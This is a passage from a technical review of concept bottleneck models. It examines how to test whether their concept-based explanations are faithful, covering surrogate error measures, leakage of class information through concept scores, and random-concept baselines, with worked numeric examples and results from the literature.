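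Their other objection is that deletion can put a nonlinear network into a state that no real input produces, where it may behave unpredictably. They cite research in which a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs hid its dependence on an undesirable feature.

An experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests how large such effects can be. When they replaced all of an image's concept scores with 0-or-1 labels from an object detector, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 49.4% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 58.6% on CUB. In their view, accuracy fell because the labels discard the scores' magnitudes, differ from the values seen in training, and miss some of the concepts in an image.

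These objections matter less for a fixed linear head, which does the same arithmetic on unrealistic scores as on realistic ones, so its contribution bars still predict its logits. The risk is greater when the edited score or embedding goes into a neural network that computes weights. In that case it helps to repeat the test with several replacement values, including scores from other inputs, and check whether the concepts keep the same ranking.

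### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja prefer to leave the model alone and calculate its output from the explanation. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, is for explanations of networks that somebody has already trained. The methods they test search the network's internal vectors for recurring directions, which serve as unnamed concepts, and assign each one an importance for a class. SURF's surrogate multiplies and adds:

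ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik P_ik(h)

Here P_ik(h) is the activation of class i's k-th concept, α_ik is its importance, and ŷ_i is the estimated logit. The surrogate has no parameters to train. Kumar and Ahuja measure its error in two ways:

logit error = average of |y_i − ŷ_i| over all inputs and classes

probability error = average over inputs of ½ Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|

The probability error runs from 0 to 1. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the error is 0.2. Kumar and Ahuja report both the logit error and the probability error because each has limitations. The scale of logits varies between networks, and averaging the logit error over many classes dilutes a mistake on the predicted class. Probabilities have a fixed scale, but they depend mostly on the classes with the highest logits.

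To test SURF, they gave it explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. The perfect explanation copies the weights of the network's own final layer. They then replaced its importances with random numbers, and then its concept directions too. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step. They compared SURF with the measures from two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, using a network that recognises 101 kinds of object. The table gives the probability error.

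| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure rebuilds the internal vector from the concept activations, then passes it through the network's own final layer. It doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect that they are random. ConceptSHAP's measure doesn't use the importances either, and it rebuilds the vector with a small trained neural network of about a million parameters. It scored the random explanation far above the perfect one. With the random explanation, the trained network recovered the right class 97.6% of the time, which may be because random directions can preserve much of the internal vector. That doesn't explain why the rate was only 9% with the perfect explanation.

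SURF ranks the three explanations correctly, though it barely separates the two bad ones. With random importances, its surrogate still predicted the same class as the network 97.5% of the time. Agreement on the top class, which the SIS also relies on, can therefore hide large errors in the other probabilities.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven explanation methods with five concepts per class, and concluded that none was faithful. On the object task, a sparse autoencoder did best, with a probability error of 0.195. ICE's surrogate agreed with the network on the top class for 98.9% of images but had a probability error of 0.628. When estimating people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average, and another method's was off by 32.6 years. Kumar and Ahuja think one cause is that most methods look for a class's concepts only in images of that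 class, so the activations are unreliable for other images. Giving a method more concepts didn't always help.

Some of these methods define importance as the output's sensitivity to a concept, and sensitivities can't necessarily be multiplied and added to reconstruct the output. A large reconstruction error may then mean that the importances have the wrong scale, even if the concepts are useful. The error is still a fair warning that the bars in an importance chart may not add up to the output.

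SURF excludes concept bottleneck models. As explained earlier, a surrogate that receives the weights and bias of a linear bottleneck or of LICEM reproduces the output exactly, so its error would always be 0. But several of SURF's criteria carry over:

- The surrogate should receive only what the reader sees. LICEM's proposed chart leaves out the bias. For a review with neither concept and a bias of 0.8, the chart would be empty and the surrogate would return 0 instead of 0.8. A chart that shows only the five longest bars leaves a similar gap.
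- The error should cover every class. A chart for the predicted class alone doesn't let a reader calculate how close the runner-up was.
- A measure should get worse when someone randomises the explanation. The logit version of the deletion test fails this check when the concepts themselves are random.
- The surrogate should be simple. One that has to use the same weights for every input is close to Debot and Marra's bottleneck mode, and its error would reveal how much the changing weights matter.

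### Correcting concept scores

De Santis and colleagues test LICEM by replacing predicted concept scores with the true labels. They raise the probability of replacing each score step by step and plot the gain in accuracy. The table gives the area under this curve, which is the average gain in percentage points if the probability runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Source of scores | CEBaB | MultiEmotions-IT | Drug |
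|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | trained on human labels | 1.86 | 10.11 | 2.47 |
| Linear bottleneck | trained on human labels | 0.51 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | trained on human labels | 1.29 | 4.55 | 2.21 |
| LICEM | trained on human labels | 2.88 | 5.42 | 3.14 |
| Concept embedding model | Mixtral's answers | 1.75 | 2.13 | 1.73 |
| Linear bottleneck | Mixtral's answers | 2.88 | 4.83 | 2.48 |
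| Deep Concept Reasoner | Mixtral's answers | 2.52 | 3.30 | 4.09 |
| LICEM | Mixtral's answers | 3.03 | 5.42 | 3.14 |

CEBaB consists of restaurant reviews, with food, service, ambiance and noise as concepts. MultiEmotions-IT consists of Italian comments on videos and advertisements, with joy, trust, sadness and surprise. LICEM has the largest gain in four of the six comparisons. (Its two figures for MultiEmotions-IT are identical to three decimals, which may be a copying mistake.)

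The gains are evidence that LICEM responds to its concept scores, but they are a poor measure of how much a model relies on them. The linear bottleneck has no side channel, yet it gained least on all three datasets when trained on human labels. When it was trained on Mixtral's answers, its gain on CEBaB was more than five times as large, although it still had no side channel. The concept embedding model had the largest gain in the table, even though its head receives only embeddings.

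The gain from correcting concept scores also depends on how many were wrong, how well the head uses correct scores, and how the model was trained. De Santis and colleagues corrected scores with a probability of 0.5 while training the embedding-based models, which taught these models to respond to corrections.

Correcting concept scores can also reveal the correct class. Shi and colleagues added a moderate amount to the score of every concept that the object detector had found in an image. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB. When they shuffled which label went with which score, accuracy was only 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on CUB. They conclude that the benefit depends on the concepts' meanings.

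But in the training images, the detector had searched only for concepts listed for the image's true class. If Shi and colleagues labelled the test images the same way, their corrections favoured concepts listed for the true class. In a separate check on ImageNet, they removed every concept the detector hadn't searched for. This raised accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5% without correcting any scores, so much of the gain from corrections could come from the list alone.

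### The causal concept effect

De Santis and colleagues also report the causal concept effect, the average change in a class's probability when someone switches a concept from absent to present:

effect of j on i = E[p_i with c_j set to 1] − E[p_i with c_j set to 0]

It runs from −1 to 1. The original measure edits the input, such as the text of a review, while the version for concept models edits the concept score.

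De Santis and colleagues found the largest effects for food and service on CEBaB and for joy and trust on MultiEmotions-IT. On average, LICEM's effects were at least as large as the concept embedding model's, and larger than those of the Deep Concept Reasoner and the linear bottleneck.

A large effect from editing concept scores doesn't show that a model relies more on the scores than on the embeddings. The concept embedding model predicts from embeddings alone and can still show a large effect, because editing a score changes the mixture of vectors that the head receives. LICEM's large effects therefore don't justify the inference by De Santis and colleagues that it relies more on the scores and should suffer less from leakage. If LICEM's code mixes vectors in the same way, part of its effect may come through the embeddings.

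A model can also depend heavily on both its concepts and its side channel. Suppose a bank sorts queries into four equally common classes: lost card, new card, lost password and new password. The only concept is "mentions a card", and the side channel encodes whether the item is lost or new. Switching the concept changes the predicted class every time, so interventions appear to work perfectly. But when the side channel is frozen, the model can predict only one card class and one password class, so half of its predictions change and the SIS is 50%.

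The causal concept effect changes the concept scores and leaves everything else in place, so it can't measure how much the rest contributes. Debot and Marra's metric keeps the concept scores fixed and changes everything else. The two measures are related, since the penalty on the side channel also strengthened responses to corrections, but a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

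Small effects are just as hard to interpret. In 2024, De Santis and colleagues suggested that the linear bottleneck's low values might indicate leakage. In 2025, they attributed the low values to the model's poor fit to the data, which seems more likely given how inaccurate it was. Large effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a concept raises the probability by 0.5 in half of the reviews and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half, its average effect is 0.

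CEBaB would allow a more informative test. It contains 2,299 original reviews, along with versions in which writers changed what a review says about a single aspect, such as the service. One could compare how much such an edit changes the logit with how much changing only the "service" score does. If editing the text lowers the logit by 3.0 and editing the score lowers it by 1.0, the other 2.0 must come through the embeddings or other concept scores.

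### Judgments by people and models

In LICEM's user study, De Santis and colleagues showed participants restaurant reviews and asked them to choose the more plausible explanation from LICEM's chart and the Deep Concept Reasoner's rule, or to choose neither. Participants also had to work out the model's prediction from its explanation. LICEM did well on both tasks, but an opaque classifier could also do well by expressing its answer as a large weight on "good food".

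For *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,700 human judgments on 900 pairs of explanations from three bottleneck models. People saw an image, its true class, and each model's prediction with its five largest contributions, then chose the more useful explanation. All three judges of a pair agreed only 31% of the time. Karadag and colleagues also had five vision-language models rate each explanation from 1 to 9 and summed the ratings. The totals matched 70.7% of people's clear preferences and 83.3% of the unanimous ones, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

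The ratings capture something other than accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the most accurate of five bottleneck models, at 84.1%, had the lowest-rated explanations. But the benchmark can't detect a bypass, because it rescales the displayed contributions to add up to 1 and omits the bias, so contributions of 2.0 and 1.0 look the same as contributions of 0.02 and 0.01 beside a bias of 3.0. The instructions to the judging models include a criterion named "Concept Faithfulness", but it concerns plausibility, since it is defined by whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance". Karadag and colleagues warn that a top rank doesn't prove that an explanation is fully faithful.

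Model judges may also be inconsistent. Li and colleagues examined a different use, in which a language model describes a concept and then predicts where the concept will be active, but rejected the resulting score because it wasn't reliable enough when repeated.

The decision-support study by Bogani and colleagues tested whether explanations help people decide correctly. Besides the email task described earlier, 342 participants identified sparrows in photographs as one of two species. They were right 73% of the time without help, 79% when they saw the model's answer, 82% when they also saw its concepts, and 83% when they could edit the concepts too. The last three figures did not differ significantly.

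About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. The accuracy of the rest was 86%, significantly higher than with the answer alone. Participants were right on 88% of the photographs where they edited a concept and on 79% of the others. In the email task, the figures were 82% and 83%, so editing brought no benefit there.

Both tasks used the same type of model, with six concepts and a fixed linear head that Bogani and colleagues trained separately from the concept detectors. In both, the sums were exact and nothing bypassed the concepts. The concepts helped more with the sparrows, which Bogani and colleagues attributed to the task being unfamiliar and the features being easy to check in the photograph.

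## Checking concept scores for hidden information

A model with no side channel can pass the deletion tests and still produce misleading bars, because the network can learn to leak information about the class through the decimals of a concept score.

### Class information in the decimals

Suppose a jointly trained bottleneck model has to tell species A from species B, and both species always have red wings. The concept "red wing" can't help. During training, however, the network learns to give it a score of 0.91 on photographs of A and 0.97 on photographs of B. Both scores mean "present", so the concept looks 100% accurate. For the difference between the two logits, the head learns a weight of 100 and a bias of −94:

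| Photograph | Score for "red wing" | Contribution | Bias | Logit of B minus logit of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| species A | 0.91 | +91 | −94 | −3 |
| species B | 0.97 | +97 | −94 | +3 |

The model now gives the right species a probability of 95%. In its chart for species B, the red wing appears as an overwhelming reason to choose B over A, although A has red wings too. If the bars are measured from the average score of 0.94, they are −3 and +3, and a chart in the label-free style would list "NOT red wing" for a bird whose wings are red.

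The sum is exact, the Sidechannel Independence Score is 100%, and deleting the concept changes the logit difference by the length of the bar. But when an expert confirms that the wing is red by setting the score to 1, the difference becomes +6 for both species, and the model classifies every A as B.

Joint training encourages this behaviour. Using scores of 0.91 and 0.97 instead of 1 adds about 0.06 to the average concept error (measured as cross-entropy) but cuts the class error from 0.69 to 0.05. The weight on the concept error, λ, would have to exceed 10 for this leak to increase the total loss. Even then, the network could use scores of 0.991 and 0.997 with a weight of 1,000 on the score, which adds a tenth as much concept error.

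A weight of 1,000 would at least look suspicious, and a penalty on large weights would discourage it. That safeguard is weaker when the head receives concept logits, as in the joint bird model of Koh and colleagues. The logits for 0.91 and 0.97 are 2.3 and 3.5, and those for 0.991 and 0.997 are 4.7 and 5.8. The logits in each pair differ by more than 1, so a weight between 5 and 6 is enough for either pair.

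The decimals in the concept scores can also separate the classes because they reflect real uncertainty about a concept. If species A usually sits with its wings folded, the network may be less certain of their colour. The head can still use this difference, and the chart then shows the effect of the wing's visibility as a contribution from its colour.

### Hard scores and their limits

Espinosa Zarlenga traces the concern to two papers from 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a score, to show that an accurate concept detector can rely on features other than those of its concept. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores, whether probabilities or logits, can let the head exploit information about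 other concepts or the class. A year later, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel for information missing from the concepts, so that the scores would no longer have to carry it. Moreau and colleagues point out that the side channel makes the model less interpretable in another way.

Another remedy is to round the scores to 0 or 1, which makes them "hard". In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) call a model "hard" only if its concept detectors and head are also trained independently. They regard such models as free of leakage by definition, since the detectors never learn from the class labels and the head receives only 0s and 1s.

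Both parts of that recipe matter, because a network that trains its rounded scores jointly with the head can still learn to encode the class by getting a few concepts wrong. The joint bird model's concept error of 3.1% amounts to three or four wrong concepts out of 112 per photograph, which is easily enough to encode the class. Independent training does not reward such errors, but a detector's mistakes can still depend on the species. For example, if species A and B both have red wings, and the detector misses them in most photographs of A but not of B, its hard score distinguishes the two species better than the true label does.

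*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), by Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, argues that training a score to predict a concept ensures that the score contains information about the concept but doesn't keep other information out. In the example above, the concept loss would be nearly as low for scores of 0.991 and 0.997 as for two identical scores. A real bottleneck would need a separate loss term that penalises the extra information.

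### Measuring the surplus

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, which the completeness score also uses. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) compares what a score reveals about the class with what the true concept label reveals. Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. Moreau and colleagues write the two measures as

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

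ICL_ij = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j)] / √(H(ĉ_i) · H(ĉ_j)))

where ĉ_i is the predicted score of concept i, c_i its true label, y the class, I the mutual information and H the entropy, or total uncertainty. In the red-wing example, the true label reveals nothing about the species and the score reveals everything, so CTL is 1, its maximum. Parisini and colleagues normalise ICL differently, so values from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

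Mutual information with a continuous score can only be estimated, and Parisini and colleagues do so using each input's three nearest neighbours. Roughly, if the inputs with the most similar scores nearly always belong to the same class, the score contains a lot of information about the class.

CTL can miss leakage because it is a difference. By the chain rule for mutual information, its numerator before clipping at zero equals

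I(ĉ_i; y | c_i) − I(c_i; y | ĉ_i)

The first term is the information about the class that the score adds to the true concept, and the second is the information that the true concept adds to the score. If a poor detector loses 0.2 bits of legitimate information about the class and gains 0.2 bits of leaked information, CTL is 0. It is also 0 whenever the true concept determines the class, whatever else the score contains.

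To avoid this problem, one can take only the inputs that truly have the concept and plot a histogram of their concept scores for each class, then do the same for the inputs without the concept. If the histograms for different classes barely overlap within either group, the score contains class information that the concept doesn't explain.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen et al., 2025) also takes an information-theoretic approach and, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, distinguishes the same two forms of leakage. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, is computed by training small networks to predict each true concept from the other concepts' scores. Parisini and colleagues found that it was often high even for hard models and varied widely when they recomputed it for the same model. It also can't detect leakage about the class.

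### Do the measures predict behaviour?

Parisini and colleagues validated CTL and ICL against what happens when someone corrects every concept. Their intervention score is

S_int = (accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts) − (accuracy of the model's own head when given the true concepts)

Subtracting from a separately trained head allows for the fact that some heads can't solve the task even with perfect concepts. The exclusive-or task from earlier, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts is present, shows how this works. A linear head can't compute it from yes-or-no values, but the following scores solve the task with weights of 20 and a bias of −25:

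| True concepts | Scores | Logit from the scores | Logit from the true concepts | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 | −23 | −25 | no |
| 1, 0 | 0.95, 0.45 | +3 | −5 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0.45, 0.95 | +3 | −5 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0.55, 0.55 | −3 | +15 | no |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and every answer is right. Given the true concepts instead of the scores, the same head gets only the first row right. If the four cases are equally common, its accuracy falls from 100% to 25%. A linear head trained on the true concepts could reach 75%, so S_int is 0.50.

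On eight datasets, including CUB and a skin lesion dataset, the two leakage measures strongly predicted differences in intervention performance between models. This is good evidence that the measures detect leakage that makes predictions worse when concepts are corrected, but weaker evidence that they detect leakage that corrections don't reveal. Parisini and colleagues say that poor performance under intervention always indicates leakage, but good performance doesn't rule it out.

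They also trained models on a small task with two concepts, where the answer is yes if at least one is present. With a concept-loss weight of 1, the scores for the first concept already clustered by class and by the other concept, although concept accuracy was essentially the same as for a hard model. With a weight of 0.01, the scores followed the class more closely than the concept.

Weak concept supervision is one of four causes they identify. The others are an incomplete concept list, a head that can't express the true relationship (as in the table above), and concept representations that can hold too much information. Concept embeddings are the extreme case of the last one.

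In their 2025 preprint, Parisini and colleagues conclude that concept embedding models leak dramatically whatever the settings, "casting serious doubt on their interpretability". They are more measured in the abstract of the 2026 journal version, where they treat these models as a case study, describe their concepts-task leakage as "present by design", and report leakage between concepts as a further finding. The later description seems fairer, since Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the vectors to hold more information than the score, but the fact that the leakage is by design doesn't make the models' explanations any more faithful.

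### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the assumption that leakage should be eliminated, arguing that accurate models need information missing from the concept list. Annotation is expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. For example, a list without "scales" makes it hard to recognise reptiles. On CUB, removing concepts reduced accuracy most in the models that limit leakage.

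The question is then how to let the information in without spoiling the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga splits each concept's representation into a part C̄_i that changes when someone corrects the concept and a residual R_i that doesn't. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain everything the input X reveals about the class Y beyond the concepts C.
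- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i). Given everything else in the bottleneck, the part that corrections change is as informative about the class as the true concept is, given the other true concepts.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term, L_int, which is the class error after every concept has been set to its true value. Under certain assumptions, including that localisation already holds, minimising this term provably achieves sufficiency. There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the corrected value is simpler than storing a second copy of the concept elsewhere.

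The experiments partly support this. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, several leaky models hardly improved when someone corrected their concepts. With a large weight on L_int, they improved as they should. An ordinary network also responded to corrections after training in which 22 of its internal units were overwritten with concept values, though nothing else taught those units to detect concepts. After this training, the units distinguished present from absent concepts with an average AUC of 81%, where 50% is chance.

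Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that leakage doesn't necessarily prevent corrections from working, and there is good evidence for this, at least on inputs similar to the training data. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), an earlier paper by Espinosa Zarlenga and others, found that leakage can stop corrections from properly improving predictions on inputs unlike the training data.

The second conclusion is that the evidence of harm to interpretability is inconclusive, since critics rarely give a testable definition of interpretability. By the usual measures, a leaky model can look as good as one without leakage. The hybrid model described earlier, whose largest weights mostly matched those of a concept-only model, was trained with an extra loss term, L_int. Without L_int, the two models shared only 2.01 of the five largest weights per class, so leakage had changed which concepts the head relied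 on, and L_int restored them. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that even a partial explanation is useful.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts well-controlled leakage about the class as useful when the concepts are incomplete, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. For example, if the score for "black throat" also rises when the crown is black, its bar includes part of the crown's effect, which an incomplete set of concepts doesn't justify.

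### What leakage does to a bar

In a bar chart, the bar for "red wing" should depend only on whether the wing is red. Any other influence on the bar harms interpretability by making the chart misleading. By this standard, the location of the leaked information matters a great deal.

In a hybrid model, the extra information has its own units, so a chart can sum their contributions into one bar labelled "other". If localisation holds, each named concept's bar still shows the contribution of that concept. In a plain bottleneck model, the concept and the leaked information share one number and therefore one bar. Correcting that number overwrites both, so this leakage isn't benign by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition either.

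L_int doesn't rule out hidden information. Suppose the red-wing model keeps its weight of 100 but has a bias of −99.9, and it scores species A at 0.91 and species B at 1.00. The logit differences are −8.9 and +0.1, so it classifies both correctly. When an expert sets both scores to 1, the difference is +0.1 for both species, and accuracy falls to 50%. No head could do better with this concept alone, so S_int is 0, and L_int is within 0.002 of its minimum. The chart still shows the red wing as the reason for choosing B.

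An auditor can make such leakage visible by splitting each contribution in two:

w · c = w · r + w · (c − r)

where r is the score rounded to 0 or 1. In the original example, the bars of +91 and +97 become +100 − 9 and +100 − 3. The first part is the same for both birds, so the whole difference between the predictions is in the second part, the contribution of the decimals. Adding up these second parts over all concepts shows how much of a logit they account for. For a head that receives concept logits, r can instead be the average value among inputs on the same side of the threshold.

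One can also remove the decimals by rounding every score to 0 or 1, then count how many predictions change, much as Debot and Marra do with side channels. A low count is good evidence that the decimals decide few predictions. A high count is harder to interpret, because the decimals may carry hidden information or express real uncertainty about the concept, or the head may respond badly to exact zeros and ones. Trying both the rounded values and the group averages helps to separate the last possibility from the other two.

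### Training against leakage

Moreau and colleagues try to prevent leakage during training. Their model, f-CBM, uses CLIP to encode an image and a text, computes concept scores from both, and adds a leakage term to the usual class and concept losses:

L_leak = [(I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y)]²

This is the square of CTL without the clipping at zero. Training with it requires an estimate of mutual information that changes smoothly with the scores. Replacing each score with a small bell curve and adding up the curves gives such an estimate. A score counts as informative if it is more common within its own class than in the data as a whole.

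They also replace the linear head with a single Kolmogorov-Arnold network layer, which learns a curve for every pair of concept and class. The table shows results with the smaller of two CLIP models. CT-CBM is an existing method that selects concepts the model can detect well and uses a side channel only during training.

| Dataset | Independent: accuracy | CTL | CT-CBM: accuracy | CTL | f-CBM: accuracy | CTL |
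|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 86.6% | 0.028 | 91.0% | 0.244 | 90.6% | 0.005 |
| DBpedia | 97.3% | 0.027 | 99.3% | 0.448 | 99.2% | 0.003 |
| N24News | 97.3% | 0.027 | 98.3% | 0.377 | 97.7% | 0.005 |
| CUB, 15 species | 66.2% | 0.032 | 70.2% | 0.029 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

On the three text and news datasets, f-CBM removes nearly all of the measured leakage and loses less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with CT-CBM. (The independent model's figures for DBpedia and N24News are identical, including two measures not shown here, which may be a copying mistake.) On CUB with the larger CLIP model, f-CBM is much more accurate than the independent model (85.3% against 72.3%) but has a higher CTL (0.045 against 0.025). This contradicts the claim by Moreau and colleagues that f-CBM leaks far less than its competitors on every dataset.

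On N24News, they also tested the two changes separately. The leakage term reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075. The new head reduced it from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error, with almost no effect on accuracy. Both results fit the causes of leakage that Parisini and colleagues list, since a more flexible head relies less on extra information in the decimals of the concept scores.

A low CTL is less reassuring when a model was trained to minimise it. The loss measures each concept separately, and N24News has 195 concepts. If the average is 0.005 per concept and each score leaks something different, the leaks could add up to 0.975, nearly all the information needed to identify the class. The loss also can't detect leaked information that offsets lost information. The "true" concept values are themselves similarity ratings from CLIP and a text model, so any class information in those ratings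 counts as legitimate.

The intervention test is therefore a useful second check. On N24News, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy kept rising as Moreau and colleagues corrected more concepts. CT-CBM became less accurate, as expected from its high CTL. The independent model improved, levelled off and then declined slightly. Leakage probably didn't cause this decline, because the model's head had learned from the true concept values.

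The new head also changes what a bar means. The logit for class o is

logit_o = s_o · Σ_i φ_io(ĉ_i)

where s_o is a learned scale and φ_io is the curve for concept i. The logit is still a sum with one term per concept, so a bar chart remains possible, but no single weight describes a concept. Its effect depends on where the score already is. For the class "Sports", the curve for "athletic performance" rises and then flattens, so beyond a certain point a higher score adds nothing.

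The bar lengths also need a new convention for zero. With a linear head, a score of 0 contributes 0. With a separate curve for each concept, adding 1 to one curve and subtracting 1 from another changes two bars but no logit, so the zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting each curve's average over the training data fixes it. The effect of editing a concept's score is the difference between two heights on its curve, which doesn't depend on the zero point.

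Replacing a linear head with a curve can also remove a warning sign. A linear head needs a weight of 100 to separate scores of 0.91 and 0.97, and a weight that large is easy to notice. A curve with a fine enough grid can rise from −3 to +3 between those two scores and stay flat everywhere else, so the bar would have an ordinary length. An auditor should therefore look at the whole curve for each important concept and check whether it changes sharply between scores that all mean "present".

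## Checking that a concept score matches its name

A concept score can be free of hidden class information and still measure something other than the concept it names. This risk is greatest in post-hoc and label-free models, because nobody has labeled the concepts in the task's own images. A "red head" score, for example, is based on photographs from another dataset or on a vision-language model's ratings of the phrase. Developers often check these models only for classification accuracy, which is very weak evidence that the scores match their names.

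### Two linear layers make one linear classifier

In most of these models, a frozen network turns the image into a vector z with d entries. A linear concept layer W_c computes k scores from z, and a linear head W_F computes the logits from the scores:

c = W_c z

logits = W_F c + b = (W_F W_c) z + b

The product W_F W_c is a single matrix, so the two layers together are one linear classifier on z. Many different pairs of layers have the same product. Suppose z has two entries, and two models compute the difference between the logits of two classes:

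| Model | Direction named "red head" | Direction named "long tail" | Head weights | W_F W_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, −1 | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | −1, 1 | (1, −1) |

For an image with z = (2, 1), the first model has scores of 2 and 1, and its bars are +2 and −1. The second has scores of 4 and 5, and its bars are −4 and +5. Both totals are +1, and the two models agree on every other image too. If the first model's names are right, a red head supports the class, but the second model's chart shows it as evidence against the class. The second model's bars still add up exactly, and editing a score still changes the logit by as much as it changes the bar.

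Random directions work just as well once there are enough of them. With k at least as large as d, a random W_c almost certainly has a left inverse W_c†, and the head W W_c† reproduces any linear classifier W, because W W_c† W_c = W. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, also bounded the error for smaller k. If w is the weight vector to be copied and λ_max is the largest variance of z in any direction, the expected squared error is at most

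λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

With half as many random concepts as dimensions, the bound is half of what it would be with no concepts at all.

Even fewer directions may be enough. The result of Schmalwasser and colleagues mentioned earlier, that about m random scores can stand in for the original vector, rests on three assumptions. The network's vectors lie in an m-dimensional linear subspace, so that z = Uu for a matrix U with m orthonormal columns. The original classifier is a linear layer W_g followed by a softmax. The concept scores are c = σ(Pz), where P holds at least m random Gaussian directions and σ is an invertible function such as tanh. The following head then reproduces the original prediction for every image:

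h(c) = softmax(W_g U (PU)† σ⁻¹(c))

Reading from the right, it undoes σ, solves for u, rebuilds z and applies the original weights.

Real networks' vectors don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. For curved surfaces, Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem showing that the number of random directions needed to preserve distances grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d. If the surface is curved, the head that recovers the vectors may have to be nonlinear.

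An experiment on CIFAR-100 used frozen random directions in place of named concepts, with one of CLIP's image networks, and trained only a sparse linear head. As the number of directions grew, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder could reconstruct the network's vectors with less error. Models with real concept lists did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions. The models' accuracy is therefore not evidence that their concept scores match their names, although the scores may still match.

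### Does a non-linear layer help?

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the collapse into one matrix the "linearity problem". On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their linear models were more than 85% accurate when the concepts were either random strings such as "gsankm" or words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law.

Their remedy is a non-linear layer, but the abstract and the method section place it differently. The abstract puts it between the concept scores and the classifier, which would make the head non-linear and break the simple relation between bars and logits. In the method section, the layer is a ReLU, which sets negative values to 0. It sits between two linear layers inside the concept encoder, and the head is still linear. The method section is more likely to describe what they built, since it gives the equations, and in that design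 the bars remain exact.

With this encoder, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Adding the ReLU alone reduced accuracy on relevant concepts from 88.0% to 82.3%. Training the head to imitate an ordinary linear classifier then raised it to about 85.5%.

The drop of 25 points makes accuracy more informative about the concept list as a whole. But it still leaves the model with random strings at roughly 60%, when guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. The reconstruction result also shows that non-linearity alone doesn't remove information. When σ is tanh, a linear head can't undo it exactly, but a small neural network can approximate the inverse. Even a linear head comes close if the scores are small, since tanh(0.1) is 0.0997. (A ReLU encoder isn't necessarily invertible, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.)

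Comparing a model with one built on random concepts tests whether its directions are useful, but not whether each direction has the right name. As with the deletion tests, swapping two names after training changes none of the results.

Tapli and colleagues also propose testing the concept list before training. A vision-language model rates how well each concept fits an image, a softmax turns the 100 highest ratings into proportions, and the entropy of these proportions measures how evenly they are spread. A relevant list should have low entropy because only a few of its concepts fit any one image.

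With SAIL, this worked well on the ImageNet subset, where the relevant list scored 3.66, the Roman law list 4.50 and the random strings 4.57 (lower is better). With CLIP, the Roman law list scored 4.42 on the CUB bird photographs, slightly better than the real bird attributes at 4.46. The result therefore depends on the vision-language model, and it can't be used to judge individual names.

### Limiting the number of concepts

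Random directions predict classes well only when a model uses many of them, so another remedy is to allow fewer concepts per decision. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of nonzero weights per class. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough concepts for people to inspect easily.

VLG-CBM gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. The concept layer learns from these labels, and a sparse linear head learns from the concept logits. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5.

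| Dataset, network | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

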